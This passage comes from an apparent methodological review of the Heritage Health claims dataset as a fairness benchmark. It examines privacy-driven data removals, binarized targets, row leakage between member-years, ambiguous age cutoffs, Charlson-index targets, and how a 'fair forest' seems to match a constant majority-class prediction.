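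The ten-year bands restrict how researchers can divide patients by age. Nobody can split them exactly at 65, the age given in the 2013 study, because people on both sides of it are in the band from 60 to 69. (The Market Makers program names this band "age_65", after its midpoint.)

Capping days in hospital doesn't affect a yes-or-no target for whether a patient spent any days there. It does limit studies of long stays, because a patient with 16 days is recorded the same way as one with 100. If older patients have most of the longest stays, the cap also makes average days look more similar across age groups than they were.

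Cutting the lists of claims removes information about the patients who use the most care. A model may therefore make more errors for them, for reasons unrelated to how doctors or insurers treat them. The files mark the affected patients, and Nguyen and Mishra include that mark in a chart of their model's most important variables. The mark, a product of the privacy process, thus became a useful predictor of hospital stays, but an ordinary insurer's records would not contain it.

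Removing whole patients is the most troubling change, because researchers can't correct for people who aren't in the files. El Emam and colleagues found that the removed patients tended to be older, have more claims and stay in hospital longer than the others.

A hypothetical example shows how this could narrow the gap between age groups. Suppose a network has 1,000 older patients, 300 of whom go to hospital, and 4,000 younger patients, 400 of whom do, so the base rates are 30% and 10%. The network then removes 100 older patients, 60 of whom went to hospital, and 100 younger patients, 20 of whom did. The base rates fall to 26.7% and 9.7%, and the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 17.

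The real effect may have been smaller, or even in the other direction, since a longer average stay doesn't prove that more of the removed patients went to hospital. But a narrower gap seems more likely, and would make fairness look easier to achieve than it is among all of HPN's patients. Because of the removals, researchers also can't use Heritage Health to test how a model treats people with HIV, who have good reason to worry about discrimination by insurers.

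Race and income are missing for the same reason. HealthLeaders Media reported in 2013 that HPN had withheld patients' socioeconomic status, along with further drug and laboratory data, for fear that someone could identify the patients. It planned to show these data to the top teams in the follow-up contest, but only on a secure website. Privacy and fairness conflict here, because the columns that would let outsiders check for discrimination would also help them identify patients.

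### Terms of use and availability

Before downloading the data, entrants had to agree not to identify or contact patients, and not to link the files to other data that would add demographic, socioeconomic or clinical details. The agreement rules out the obvious way to study race, linking the claims to the hospital discharge database that records it. Breaking the rule wouldn't have helped much, since El Emam and colleagues estimated that someone who tried to match the two sources would get at most about 1.7% of the records right.

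The rules may also forbid sharing the data. A reader of the Market Makers blog who asked for a copy of the finished table was told that the rules probably didn't allow it. Copies circulate anyway. For example, *claims* (2019), a help page for a GitHub package, describes a table of claims taken from the contest "with some data preparation".

Researchers were still publishing results on Heritage Health in 2025, so a determined person can probably find the data in 2026. However, the official files may no longer be available, and people who never entered the contest may not have permission to use a copy. Adult and German Credit have open licenses, which may be one reason far more researchers use them. Comparing a secondhand copy's row counts and age bands with the original description can reveal alterations that might otherwise change the results unnoticed.

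## Turning days in hospital into a yes-or-no prediction

Entrants in the Heritage contest had to predict how many days a patient would spend in hospital, but most fairness papers that use its data predict a yes or a no. Zemel and colleagues made this change in 2013 by predicting whether a patient would spend any days in hospital in a given year. Later papers changed both the target and the age groups, so "Heritage Health" now refers to several prediction tasks.

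### Any days or none

Zemel and colleagues most likely converted the number of days to a yes-or-no outcome because their method was designed for one, though they don't explain the choice. The method defines the target as a variable with two values, keeps each prototype's score between 0 and 1, and penalizes errors with a formula for yes-or-no outcomes. The rival methods had similar limits. Logistic regression predicts a probability, and massaging swaps one recorded outcome for the other, which only works if there are two.

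Zemel and colleagues could have adapted their method to predict the number of days by replacing the prediction term in its loss with a squared error and letting the prototypes' scores exceed 1. The terms for fairness and lost information could have stayed the same, because they don't use the target. But the researchers would then have had nothing to compare their predictions with.

Four invented patients show what the conversion loses. The fourth column gives the logarithm that the contest used for scoring.

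| Patient | Age group | Days in hospital | ln(1 + days) | Any days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Younger | 0 | 0 | No |
| B | Younger | 1 | 0.69 | Yes |
| C | Older | 0 | 0 | No |
| D | Older | 14 | 2.71 | Yes |

A yes-or-no label for whether a patient spends any time in hospital treats one night and two weeks as the same outcome. Suppose half of the older patients stay two weeks, half of the younger patients stay one night, and the rest are not admitted. Both age groups have a base rate of 50%, although the older patients average seven days in hospital and the younger ones half a day. A perfect yes-or-no classifier would have no demographic parity gap on these patients, while perfect predictions of the number of days would differ by an average of 6.5 days between the groups.

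The conversion also hides differences in the size of errors. A classifier that finds only patient D and one that finds only patient B are both right about three of the four patients. But a model that predicts 14 days for D and zero for the others gets a contest score of 0.35, while one that predicts one day for B and zero for the others gets 1.35, where lower is better. That difference would matter a great deal to a health network deciding how many beds it needs.

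Whether a patient spends any days in hospital is a reasonable target for HPN, which wanted to prevent hospital stays. A nurse who calls a patient before an emergency doesn't need to know how long the stay would have been. The yes-or-no label does more harm when a researcher uses it to measure how ill people are, because it counts a night of observation the same as a serious operation.

### Predicting the number itself

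Raff and colleagues tested their fair decision trees on both versions of the task. An ordinary tree chooses, at each step, the question that reveals most about the outcome. Their version subtracts what the question reveals about the protected attribute:

$$G_{\text{fair}}=G_{\text{outcome}}-G_{\text{protected}}$$

For a number, such as days or age, G depends on how far the question moves the average:

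$$G=\frac{1}{3}\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\,\min\left(\frac{|\mu_i-\mu|}{\sigma},\,3\right)$$

Here the question divides n patients into branches, and branch i has nᵢ patients who spent an average of μᵢ days in hospital. Before the division, the average is μ and the standard deviation is σ. The paper prints the formula as one minus this amount, which would give better scores to questions that leave the average days unchanged. That is probably an error, because the appendix describes a measure that gives no penalty when the averages stay the same.

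The table gives the results for the number of days. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. "Numeric age" means the method protected age as a number instead of as two groups.

| Model | Squared error | Gap between age groups | Largest gap at any age cut | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 2.722 | 0.0011 | 0.0024 | 0.416 |
| Tree | 2.904 | 0.0006 | 0.0057 | 1.029 |
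| Fair tree | 2.662 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.096 |
| Fair tree, numeric age | 2.663 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.070 |
| Forest | 2.735 | 0.0021 | 0.0022 | 1.046 |
| Fair forest | 2.664 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.137 |
| Fair forest, numeric age | 2.664 | 0.0007 | 0.0010 | 0.069 |

The fair versions had smaller errors than the ordinary ones. The ordinary trees probably overfitted, learning quirks of the training patients that didn't carry over to others, and the fairness term limited this. An ordinary tree's prediction differed from the average for similar patients by about a day, and a fair tree's by a tenth of a day or less, so the fair trees distinguished much less between patients. Raff and colleagues don't report the error of predicting the average for everyone, so we can't tell from the table how much the fair models learned beyond that average.

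The reported gaps are implausibly small. If they are in days, the linear regression's gap of 0.0011 is about a minute and a half. A linear regression with a column for the age group reproduces each group's average on the data used to fit it, so this result would mean that older and younger patients spent almost exactly the same time in hospital. Yet Malitskaia found that age alone explained 4.4% of the variation in days on the contest's logarithmic scale. In the yes-or-no version, the 2013 logistic regression had a gap of 10.6 percentage points between the age groups. If the share of patients who spent at least one day in hospital were 10.6 points higher among older patients, the gap in average days would be at least 0.106, nearly a hundred times the reported 0.0011. Raff and colleagues may have rescaled the figures, or the age column may not have separated the patients as they intended.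 Either way, their conclusion that the regression task "leaves little room for improvement" needs checking.

Even with reliable figures, a small gap between groups in average predictions would be weak evidence of fairness. Suppose older patients average 0.9 days in hospital and younger ones 0.3, and there are twice as many younger patients. A model that predicts an average of 0.5 days for each group has no gap and gets the overall average right, but it underestimates the older group's average by 0.4 days and overestimates the younger group's by 0.2. If HPN used these predictions to set each group's budget for extra care, the older patients would get too little.

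Comparing the average error in each group would reveal this problem. A measure closer to equalized odds would compare predictions only among patients who spent the same number of days in hospital, but it would be noisy for long stays because few patients spend exactly nine or eleven days there. Comparing averages is not enough if HPN sends nurses to the patients with the highest predictions, because two groups can have the same average prediction and the same average error while one has more extreme predictions and gets most of the visits.

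A more lasting contribution from Raff and colleagues is to compute the gap at every possible dividing age and report the largest, so a method can't look fair merely because it was fitted to one age cut. They also extended the gap to more than two groups. For k groups, they add up the distances between each group's average prediction and the overall average, then multiply by 2/k. With two groups, this equals the ordinary gap between their average predictions.

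Few fairness papers predict the number of days itself. *Fairness-enhancing mixed effects deep learning improves fairness on in- and out-of-distribution clustered (non-iid) data* (2023) does, using Heritage Health to check that its method works for regression as well as classification.

Another way to avoid regression is to treat each number of days as a separate class. *Predicting hospitalization for patients* (Yerou, 2013), a student paper written during the contest, did this with a classification tree. Such a tree treats all wrong classes alike, so predicting 15 days for someone who stays one day counts as no worse than predicting two. The tree's best version had an error of 0.634 in the contest, much worse than the 0.522 from predicting zero days for everyone. Yerou had chosen the tree over other models because its score was the highest, apparently mistaking the measure of error for one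 of accuracy.

### One patient, two rows

The 147,473 rows in the 2013 study are member-years. El Emam and colleagues released data on only about 113,000 people, so more than 34,000 of them must have two rows. The 2013 study describes the rows as patients, the survey *Algorithmic Fairness* repeats this, and Fabris and colleagues give a figure of about 150,000 patients.

The Market Makers program, published in *Code for a Respectable HHP Model*, matches each patient's claims from one year with that patient's days in hospital in the next. It does this for both years of training data and stacks the two tables. According to Yerou, each table covers people who made a claim in one year and were still members of HPN in the next. Someone who met both conditions twice has two rows in the combined table.

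Before training, the program deletes the patient's ID and the year. That did no harm in the contest, where Kaggle judged the predictions on a later year. But a fairness researcher who splits the stacked table at random can put one of a person's rows in the training data and the other in the test data.

If a researcher holds back 30% of the rows for testing, the chance of separating a person's two rows is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. More than 14,000 people would then have one row in the training data and one in the test set, where their rows would make up about a third of the total. With ten-fold cross-validation, which tests each tenth of the rows on a model trained on the other nine-tenths, the training data would include the same person's other row for about 42% of the tested rows. The main text of the 2013 study doesn't state whether each person's rows were kept together.

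A patient with diabetes or heart failure has similar claims from year to year, so a flexible model could partly memorize individual patients instead of learning patterns that apply to patients in general. Its measured accuracy would then be higher than its accuracy on new patients. This effect is probably small for logistic regression, which can't easily memorize individuals, and larger for deep trees and neural networks, so leakage may also distort comparisons between methods.

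The consistency measure has a related weakness because Zemel and colleagues searched the full dataset for each row's nearest neighbors, and a patient's nearest neighbor may be the same patient a year earlier. When that happens, the measure partly tests whether a model treats one person alike in two different years, which is much easier than treating similar people alike.

How to split the rows depends on what the researcher wants to show. To show that a method works for new patients, a researcher should keep each person's rows on one side of the split. Training on the first year's rows and testing on the second's is reasonable for showing that the method works for the same network a year later, even though many people are in both years. Yerou cross-validated within each year separately, which also keeps each person on one side of the split, though the stated reason was that Matlab couldn't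 load all the data at once.

The tables also leave out anyone who died or left HPN before the next year began. Older people die more often, so the data are probably missing more of the sickest older patients than of the sickest younger ones. This would narrow the difference between the age groups, as removing patients for privacy reasons probably did.

### "Over 65" in ten-year bands

Zemel and colleagues compared patients over 65 with everyone else, while Raff and colleagues used 65 or over. The two rules differ only for 65-year-olds, but researchers can't apply either as written to the released files, which put everyone from 60 to 69 in one age band.

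A likely explanation is the column names in the Market Makers program, which calls this band "age_65" and the next "age_75". A researcher who read these names as ages would find patients aged 65, 75 and 85, and none in between. Choosing patients "over 65" would then include everyone from 70 up, and choosing those "65 or over" would include everyone from 60 up.

This is an inference from the column names, and neither paper states in its main text how it assigned the band. But it fits Raff and colleagues' remark that age was originally numeric. Age isn't numeric in the released files, though it would be in a table that replaced each band with its midpoint.

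If the inference is right, two papers that seem to use the same age groups put patients in their sixties in different groups. Suppose that 70 of a network's 700 patients under 60 go to hospital, along with 15 of its 100 patients in their sixties and 60 of its 200 patients aged 70 or over. Dividing them at 60 gives base rates of 25% for the older group and 10% for the younger, a difference of 15 percentage points. Dividing them at 70 gives 30% and 10.6%, a difference of more than 19 points. A perfect classifier would therefore have a larger parity gap in the second case, for the same patients.

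The program puts missing ages in a separate column, so a researcher who defines the older group by the columns for older bands will count everyone of unknown age as young. The bands give a person's age at the first claim in year 1, so some people in the 60-to-69 band had turned 70 by their second row.

Some later papers chose age cutoffs that match the boundaries of the age bands. Dai and colleagues, for example, compare people over 60 with younger people. A researcher who wants to reproduce the 2013 task should probably report results for cutoffs at both 60 and 70.

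### A different target: the Charlson index

Several papers predict something other than hospital stays. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), which studies models that can pass difficult cases to a human decision-maker, predicts whether a patient's Charlson Comorbidity Index is above zero. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) and *SoFaiR* (2022), both about fair representations, also use the index.

The index estimates a patient's ten-year risk of death by adding up points for their illnesses. Yerou explains that each condition, such as heart disease or cancer, scores 1, 2, 3 or 6 points depending on how dangerous it is. The Heritage files group the totals into 0, 1–2, 3–4, and 5 or more.

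| Work | First published | Rows | Target | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zemel and colleagues | 2013 | 147,473 | Any days in hospital | Age, over 65 or not |
| Raff and colleagues | 2017 | 147,471 | Any days; number of days | Age, 65 or over or not; age as a number |
| *Predict Responsibly* | 2017 | 66,813 | Charlson index above 0 | Age, over or under 70 |
| *Fair Normalizing Flows* | 2021 | Over 55,000 | Highest Charlson index | Age, over or under 60 |
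| *SoFaiR* | 2022 | About 95,000 | Charlson index above 0 | Sex and age combined, 18 groups |

The 18 groups in *SoFaiR* are presumably the combinations of two sexes and nine age bands. Two papers from 2025 also predict the index. Tayebi and colleagues protect age in nine groups, while *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* protects sex and adds a task of predicting whether a patient is over 50. In most of the earlier versions, a fair representation was supposed to hide age.

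The row counts vary almost as much as the targets. The counts in *Predict Responsibly* and *Fair Normalizing Flows* are consistent with a single year's patients, with incomplete records removed. *SoFaiR* combines three years of claims and dates them to 2011 to 2013, the years of the contest. The claims must be older, since Kaggle released the last of them in June 2011. Dai and colleagues have 184,308 rows, 36,835 more than the 2013 study. The extra rows probably come from year 3, for which the following year's days in hospital were never made public.

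The Charlson index also differs from days in hospital in when it was recorded. HPN's days in hospital come from the year after the claims, so a model has to forecast them, whereas the index is a column in the claims themselves. El Emam and colleagues created it from the diagnosis codes on each claim to avoid publishing the codes. A model that predicts the index from the same claims is therefore inferring information that doctors had already recorded.

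This makes it easy to include the answer in the inputs by accident. The Market Makers program summarizes the index for each patient and year in five columns: its maximum, minimum, average, range and standard deviation. If a researcher uses the maximum as the target and leaves the other columns in the inputs, a model can calculate the target exactly by adding the minimum to the range.

It is often unclear whether papers remove these columns. The dataset descriptions in *SoFaiR* and the 2025 paper on high-confidence guarantees don't mention it. The code for either paper may still remove them, and accuracy well below 100% would suggest that it does. But removing the five columns isn't enough to turn the task into a forecast. *SoFaiR* lists diagnoses among its inputs, and El Emam and colleagues derived the 45 groups of conditions in the files from the same codes as the index. An input that counts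 claims for heart failure or stroke therefore counts some of the illnesses that add points to the index.

The task can still test whether an algorithm can hide age or sex while keeping other information. But high accuracy on the Charlson target doesn't show that a method can forecast anyone's health, and it isn't comparable with accuracy in predicting hospital stays.

Demographic parity is also an odd goal for this target. Chronic illness becomes more common with age, so a model that satisfied parity would have to predict it as often for people in their twenties as for people in their eighties, which would be medically wrong. Parity makes more sense if the prediction is used to make a decision that shouldn't depend on age, but the papers' task is only to predict the index.

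### Does hospital use measure need?

HPN's plan to offer earlier care to people likely to be hospitalized assumes that people who use hospitals more need more help. The best-known evidence against such assumptions comes from a study outside the Heritage data, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care.

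Obermeyer and colleagues had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from earlier insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically considered patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%. The researchers compared these scores with a separate measure of health, the number of chronic illnesses active in the year of the prediction.

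At the cut-off for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. This happened because Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Choosing patients so as to remove this difference in health would have raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

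The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both races, so testing it against its own target would have revealed little wrong. To find the bias, the researchers needed a second measure of what the target was supposed to represent. They also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses.

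Days in hospital may be a better measure of need than cost, since treatment for a stroke or a broken hip is rarely optional. But a patient with zero recorded days may have been healthy, had good care at home, or been unable to get to a hospital. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits, so one kind of use can understate need while another overstates it. The patients in that study were all insured, as HPN's were, so insurance alone doesn't remove the problem.

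Nobody can repeat their main comparison on Heritage Health, because the files don't record race. A researcher could still check whether older and younger patients with the same Charlson index spend different amounts of time in hospital the following year. This would be a better use of the index than making it the target, but the index is still flawed because it comes from insurance claims, and someone who never sees a doctor has no recorded illnesses.

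The 2013 task also leaves open whether a positive prediction is good or bad for an older patient. Suppose a network has 1,000 older patients, 300 of whom will go to hospital, and 4,000 younger ones, 400 of whom will. It can afford 700 preventive nurse visits. With perfect predictions, it would send nurses to the 700 patients who will go to hospital. Demographic parity would require it to visit 14% of each group, or 140 older and 560 younger patients. At least 160 older patients would then go to hospital without a visit, and at least 160 visits would go to younger patients who were never going to need a hospital.

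Equal opportunity suits this case better because it requires that patients who will go to hospital be equally likely to get a visit in both groups. Parity would be easier to justify if doctors admitted older people more readily than their health required, since the recorded stays would then overstate their need.

If an insurer used the same predictions to refuse or overcharge people, parity would benefit the 160 older patients, because the insurer would flag fewer of them. The false-positive rate would matter most to people who stayed healthy and paid more anyway. The Heritage data contain neither nurses' visits nor insurance prices, so a smaller reported gap between the age groups doesn't show whether older patients would be better or worse off.

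## A top score that a constant prediction would also reach

Neither the 2013 study nor the paper that replicated its procedure reported a majority-class baseline. Raff and colleagues tested a "fair forest" on German Credit, Adult and Heritage Health and described the results as state of the art. On all three datasets, the forest's accuracy is almost exactly that of a model that predicts the most common class for everyone.

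### How a fair tree chooses its questions

As in the regression version, a fair tree scores each question by what it reveals about the outcome minus what it reveals about the protected attribute. For a column with two values, Raff and colleagues measure how mixed a set of people is with a rescaled version of Gini impurity:

$$I=4p(1-p)$$

Here p is the share of people with one of the values. The impurity I is 0 when everyone has the same value and 1 when the set is evenly split. A question's gain is the impurity before the question minus the average impurity of its branches, weighted by branch size.

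An invented group of 100 people, roughly resembling those in Adult, has 67 men and 33 women, and 24 of the 100 have high incomes. Forty of the men are husbands, and 18 of these husbands have high incomes. (In Adult, Ravishankar and colleagues found high incomes among 45% of husbands and 9% of other men.) Asking whether someone is a husband has a gain of 0.12 for income but 0.29 for sex, so its fair score is 0.12 − 0.29 = −0.17.

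Suppose also that 10 of the men and 5 of the women live with their parents, and none of these 15 has a high income. Asking whether someone lives with their parents has a gain of only 0.04 for income but practically none for sex, so the fair tree uses this question first. One branch then contains no high earners, and in the other 24 of 85 people (28%) are high earners. A tree usually predicts the most common outcome in each final branch, which is "no" in both, so this tree predicts "no" for everyone even though the question is informative about income. If all the trees in a forest do this, the forest also predicts "no" for everyone.

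Something similar may have happened in the real experiment. Raff and colleagues report that the most important column for the fair forest was "relationship" on Adult and housing on German Credit, so the trees did split the data.

### The published scores beside the baseline

The table gives the accuracy and demographic parity gap, in percentage points, of each model compared. The last row is an addition.

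| Model | German: accuracy | German: gap | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | Heritage: accuracy | Heritage: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 68.90% | 3.81 | 83.64% | 35.63 | 84.04% | 2.07 |
| Forest | 69.70% | 0.59 | 85.01% | 30.38 | 84.72% | 0.07 |
| Fair tree | 69.90% | 0.82 | 75.11% | 0.67 | 84.74% | 0.01 |
| Fair forest | 70.00% | 0 | 75.30% | 0 | 84.74% | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 67.90% | 12.73 | 67.87% | 18.92 | 75.47% | 10.64 |
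| Penalized logistic regression | 59.53% | 1.11 | 67.58% | 2.64 | 72.12% | 1.74 |
| Massaging with naive Bayes | 68.88% | 5.74 | 78.47% | 1.36 | 68.78% | 12.00 |
| 2013 recoding | 59.09% | 0.42 | 70.23% | 0.06 | 73.65% | 0.00 |
| Majority-class baseline | 70.00% | 0 | 75.22% | 0 | about 84.7% (inferred) | 0 |

The fair forest also had an inconsistency of zero on each dataset.

The baseline for German Credit is exactly 70%, because 700 of the 1,000 loans are good. For Adult, it depends slightly on which rows are used. It is 75.2% for everyone with complete records, and *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) reports 75.4% for the standard test set. The fair forest's 75.30% lies between the two, so a slightly different copy or split of the data could explain the mismatch.

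The contest's scores allow a rough estimate of how often a constant prediction would be right on Heritage Health. Predicting zero days for everyone scored 0.522, and the best constant guess scored 0.486. The difference between the squares of these scores is the square of the average of ln(1 + days), so that average is 0.190. If the hidden results had the same 15-day cap as the released files, each patient with any days in hospital had a value of ln(1 + days) between ln 2 (0.69) and ln 16 (2.77). The scores are then possible only if between 13% and 20% of patients spent any days in hospital, so predicting "none" for everyone would be right 80% to 87% of the time.

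This check can't confirm the exact figure because it concerns year 4, and the fair forest's data came from earlier years. But the fair tree also had an accuracy of 84.74%, as did the versions of the tree and the forest that protected age as a number. Four models would be unlikely to have the same accuracy unless they predicted the same outcome for nearly everyone.

### Could the forest have made real predictions?

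Matching the baseline's accuracy doesn't prove that a model is constant. On German Credit, a model that labeled 40 borrowers bad and was right about 20 of them would also be 70% accurate. But it would have no gap only if it labeled the same share of younger and older borrowers bad, and no inconsistency only if it gave every borrower the same label as all of that borrower's nearest neighbors. The same would have to be true on all three datasets, one of which has 147,471 rows.

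The test that protected each column in turn also suggests that the forest made constant predictions on German Credit and Heritage Health, where the gap was always zero and the accuracy never changed. If the forest had used people's characteristics, its results should have changed at least slightly when a different one was protected. On Adult, accuracy averaged about 80%, and sex was the only attribute for which the gap fell to zero. So the method can make predictions that differ between people, but it seems to stop doing so on Adult when sex is protected.

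The fair forest therefore very probably made the same prediction for everyone on each of the three tasks. This is inferred from the published scores; Raff and colleagues do not say it. The number of positive predictions would confirm it or rule it out, but their table of scores doesn't include that number.

If the inference is right, two of the paper's other conclusions need to be reexamined. The paper suggests that forests tend to be fairer than single trees even without the penalty, and that the penalty can improve accuracy. But the forest without the penalty already made almost the same prediction for everyone on German Credit and Heritage Health, with an inconsistency of 0.002 and 0.0005 respectively. The penalty raised accuracy from 69.70% to 70.00% on German Credit and from 84.72% to 84.74% on Heritage Health, as one would expect if it removed the last few unusual predictions and most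 of these were wrong.

### The 2013 method on Heritage Health

Zemel and colleagues' recoding is less accurate than the baseline on all three datasets, by 11 points on German Credit, 5 on Adult and 11 on Heritage Health. Massaging is the only fairness method in the table that clearly beats the baseline, and it does so only on Adult.

Part of the shortfall may come from the 2013 accuracy formula, under which a cautious score loses points even when it is on the right side of 0.5. On Heritage Health the method had no gap and no inconsistency, which suggests that everyone received the same score, p. If 84.74% of the rows have no days in hospital, then

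$$0.8474\,(1-p)+0.1526\,p=0.7365,\qquad\text{so } p\approx0.16$$

That is close to 15.3%, the share of all rows with any days in hospital, and about the score a model would give every patient if it had learned nothing about individual patients. With a cut-off of 0.5, these scores would all become "no" and the accuracy would rise to 84.74%. The fair forest's 11-point lead on this dataset may therefore come entirely from rounding.

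### Why Delta rewards giving everyone the same answer

On Adult, the ordinary forest has a Delta of 0.546 (0.850 − 0.304) and the fair forest 0.753. Delta therefore ranks the fair forest, which probably finds no high earners, above a model that is nearly ten points more accurate. The ordinary forest's gap is unusually large, but even with a gap of 17 points its Delta would be only 0.68.

If a model predicts "no" for all N people, changing one prediction to a correct "yes" raises accuracy by 1/N and the gap by 1/n, where n is the size of that person's group. Because n is smaller than N, the gap rises by more than accuracy does and Delta falls. About two-thirds of the people in Adult are men, so the first correct "yes" for a high-earning man raises the gap 1.5 times as much as it raises accuracy. Delta can improve only if the model also predicts "yes" for people in the other group, which is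 harder to do correctly when few of them have positive outcomes.

Even a perfect model would have only a slightly higher Delta than a constant prediction. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) reports that in its copy of Adult, predicting every recorded outcome correctly would produce a gap of 19.7 points, while predicting "no" for everyone would be 75.6% accurate. The perfect model's Delta would therefore be 0.803, compared with 0.756 for the constant prediction.

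When positive outcomes are rarer, a constant prediction can score higher than a perfect model. Suppose 80 of the 500 people in one group have a positive outcome and 20 of the 500 in the other. A perfect model has an accuracy of 1 and a gap of 0.12, for a Delta of 0.88. Predicting a negative outcome for everyone gives an accuracy of 0.90 and no gap, for a Delta of 0.90.

### Measures that expose a constant prediction

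The simplest remedy is to print the baseline next to the results. Readers can then see when an accuracy figure is uninformative, but the baseline doesn't help them choose between two models that both beat it.

*Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* reports balanced accuracy to avoid rewarding constant predictions. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. A constant prediction gets every case in one class right and every case in the other wrong, so it always scores 50%.

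Balanced accuracy can also show that a model has learned more than its ordinary accuracy suggests. Le Quy and colleagues' logistic regression on German Credit had an accuracy of 69.7%, about the same as the baseline, but its balanced accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 50% for a constant prediction.

The drawback is that balanced accuracy weights errors by how rare each outcome is. On German Credit, misclassifying a bad borrower counts 2.3 times as much as misclassifying a good one (700/300), although the dataset's cost matrix sets the ratio at five. On Heritage Health, missing a patient who goes to hospital would count about 5.6 times as much as a false alarm, regardless of how much harm each error does.

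Ranking measures don't require a cut-off. The most common one, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Identical scores for everyone give 0.5. But a model can rank people well and still make the same decision about all of them. In the invented tree above, people who live with their parents score 0 and everyone else scores 0.28. The ranking is informative, even though nobody reaches the cut-off of 0.5. The fair forest's scores may have been informative in the same way, and a lower cut-off might have shown this, though possibly with a larger gap.

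### Drawing the whole curve

A single pair of numbers also doesn't show how a method could perform at other settings. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) runs each method at many settings and plots accuracy against the gap. It then subtracts the accuracy of a random or majority baseline and summarizes the curve as an area, so a constant prediction gets no credit.

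Suppose the baseline is 75% accurate and the recorded outcomes have a gap of 20 points. A method reaches 80% accuracy with a gap of 5 points, and 84% with a gap of 10. It beats the baseline by 5 points when the permitted gap is between 5 and 10 points, and by 9 points when the permitted gap is between 10 and 20. The area is 5 × 5 + 10 × 9 = 115. Dividing by the largest possible area, 20 × 25 = 500, gives 0.23. Gupta and colleagues divide by a smaller maximum, which allows for the errors that even a perfect classifier must make to reduce the gap.

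The paper's own method scored 0.307 on Adult, and five other methods scored between 0.087 and 0.251. Even the best method covered less than a third of the possible area, which is more informative than its accuracy alone.

The area still depends on choices that have little to do with fairness. It gives equal weight to every permitted gap, including ones that a user would never accept. Gupta and colleagues tried 90 combinations of settings for one rival method and only 10 for another, and more attempts give a method more chances to extend its curve. The area also varies with the classifier that uses the recoded data. One rival's area on Adult was 0.264 with a support vector machine and 0.089 with a random forest.

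An accuracy-fairness curve can also include a deliberately crude baseline. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) builds one with a tool called Fairea, which alters a growing share of an ordinary model's predictions and records the accuracy and fairness at each step. A fairness method counts as having a good trade-off only if it beats the resulting line.

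The simplest line of this kind comes from overwriting a random share s of the predictions with the most common outcome. On average, the gap shrinks to (1 − s) times its original size, and accuracy moves the same fraction s of the way toward the baseline. Tayebi and colleagues' ordinary neural network on Adult had an accuracy of 84.5% and a gap of 18.6 points. Random overwriting could reduce that gap to 2.6 points with an accuracy of about 77%, while their supervised method kept 84.4% at that gap. Another method, CVIB, had an accuracy of 81.3% and a gap of 13.5 points, slightly worse than the roughly 82% that overwriting would give at the same gap. The comparison is approximate because Tayebi and colleagues report the largest gap from five runs.

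*ABCFair* (2024) cites a stricter comparison by Cruz and Hardt, who found that methods applied before or during training never achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than setting a separate cut-off for each group on the best available classifiers. A method that beats a constant prediction may still do worse than these separate cut-offs.

### What papers from 2025 report

Ravishankar and colleagues compare their method only with the 2013 method. In the scenario closest to the original tasks, its accuracy was 65.7% on German Credit, below the 70% that a constant prediction would reach, and 76.7% on Adult, less than two points above that dataset's baseline. Its 84.6% on Heritage Health is close to the fair forest's score, although their version of the dataset has more rows and may have a different baseline. They correctly report an improvement in accuracy over the 2013 method,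 but that method is easy to beat.

Tayebi and colleagues plot the trade-off on all three datasets, but their results table has no row for a constant prediction. Such a row would have shown that two competing methods on German Credit, at 68% and 69.5%, did no better than calling every borrower good. The paper's own method reached 78%.

Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, also draw curves for Adult and Heritage Health. They include an ordinary neural network for comparison, but no constant prediction. They found that Gupta and colleagues' method often produced the same gap with different accuracies, and concluded that it was unreliable. All three papers that draw curves report that their own method has the best trade-off overall, so drawing curves doesn't remove the advantage researchers get from choosing their rivals' settings.

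*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* does report what constant predictions would achieve on Adult. These baselines take up only two rows in a table of dataset statistics, one for predicting "no" for everyone and one for predicting "yes".

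## How far results change with data preparation and random splits

A baseline shows whether a method has learned anything, but two researchers who test the same methods on the same dataset may still rank them differently. They may prepare the data differently, their random splits may put different people in the test set, or one researcher may tune a favored method more carefully than its rivals.

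### Ten random splits

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, compared four fairness methods and four ordinary classifiers on five datasets, including Adult and German Credit. They ran each method on the same ten random splits, training on two-thirds of the rows and testing on the rest. Many earlier papers had bundled the data preparation with the code for a single method, which made such comparisons difficult. The four fairness methods did not include the 2013 recoding.

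One of the fairness measures was the ratio between the rates at which two groups receive positive predictions, where 1 means parity. If a classifier predicts a high income for 10% of women and 25% of men, the ratio is 0.4.

No method was both the most accurate and the fairest on every dataset, and a single method's results varied a lot between splits. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, a method by Zafar and colleagues that limits the link between predictions and sex seemed to offer the best balance of accuracy and fairness. But its ratio varied so much between splits that Friedler and colleagues hesitated to prefer it, and a paper that reported only one favorable split could have presented it as the clear winner.

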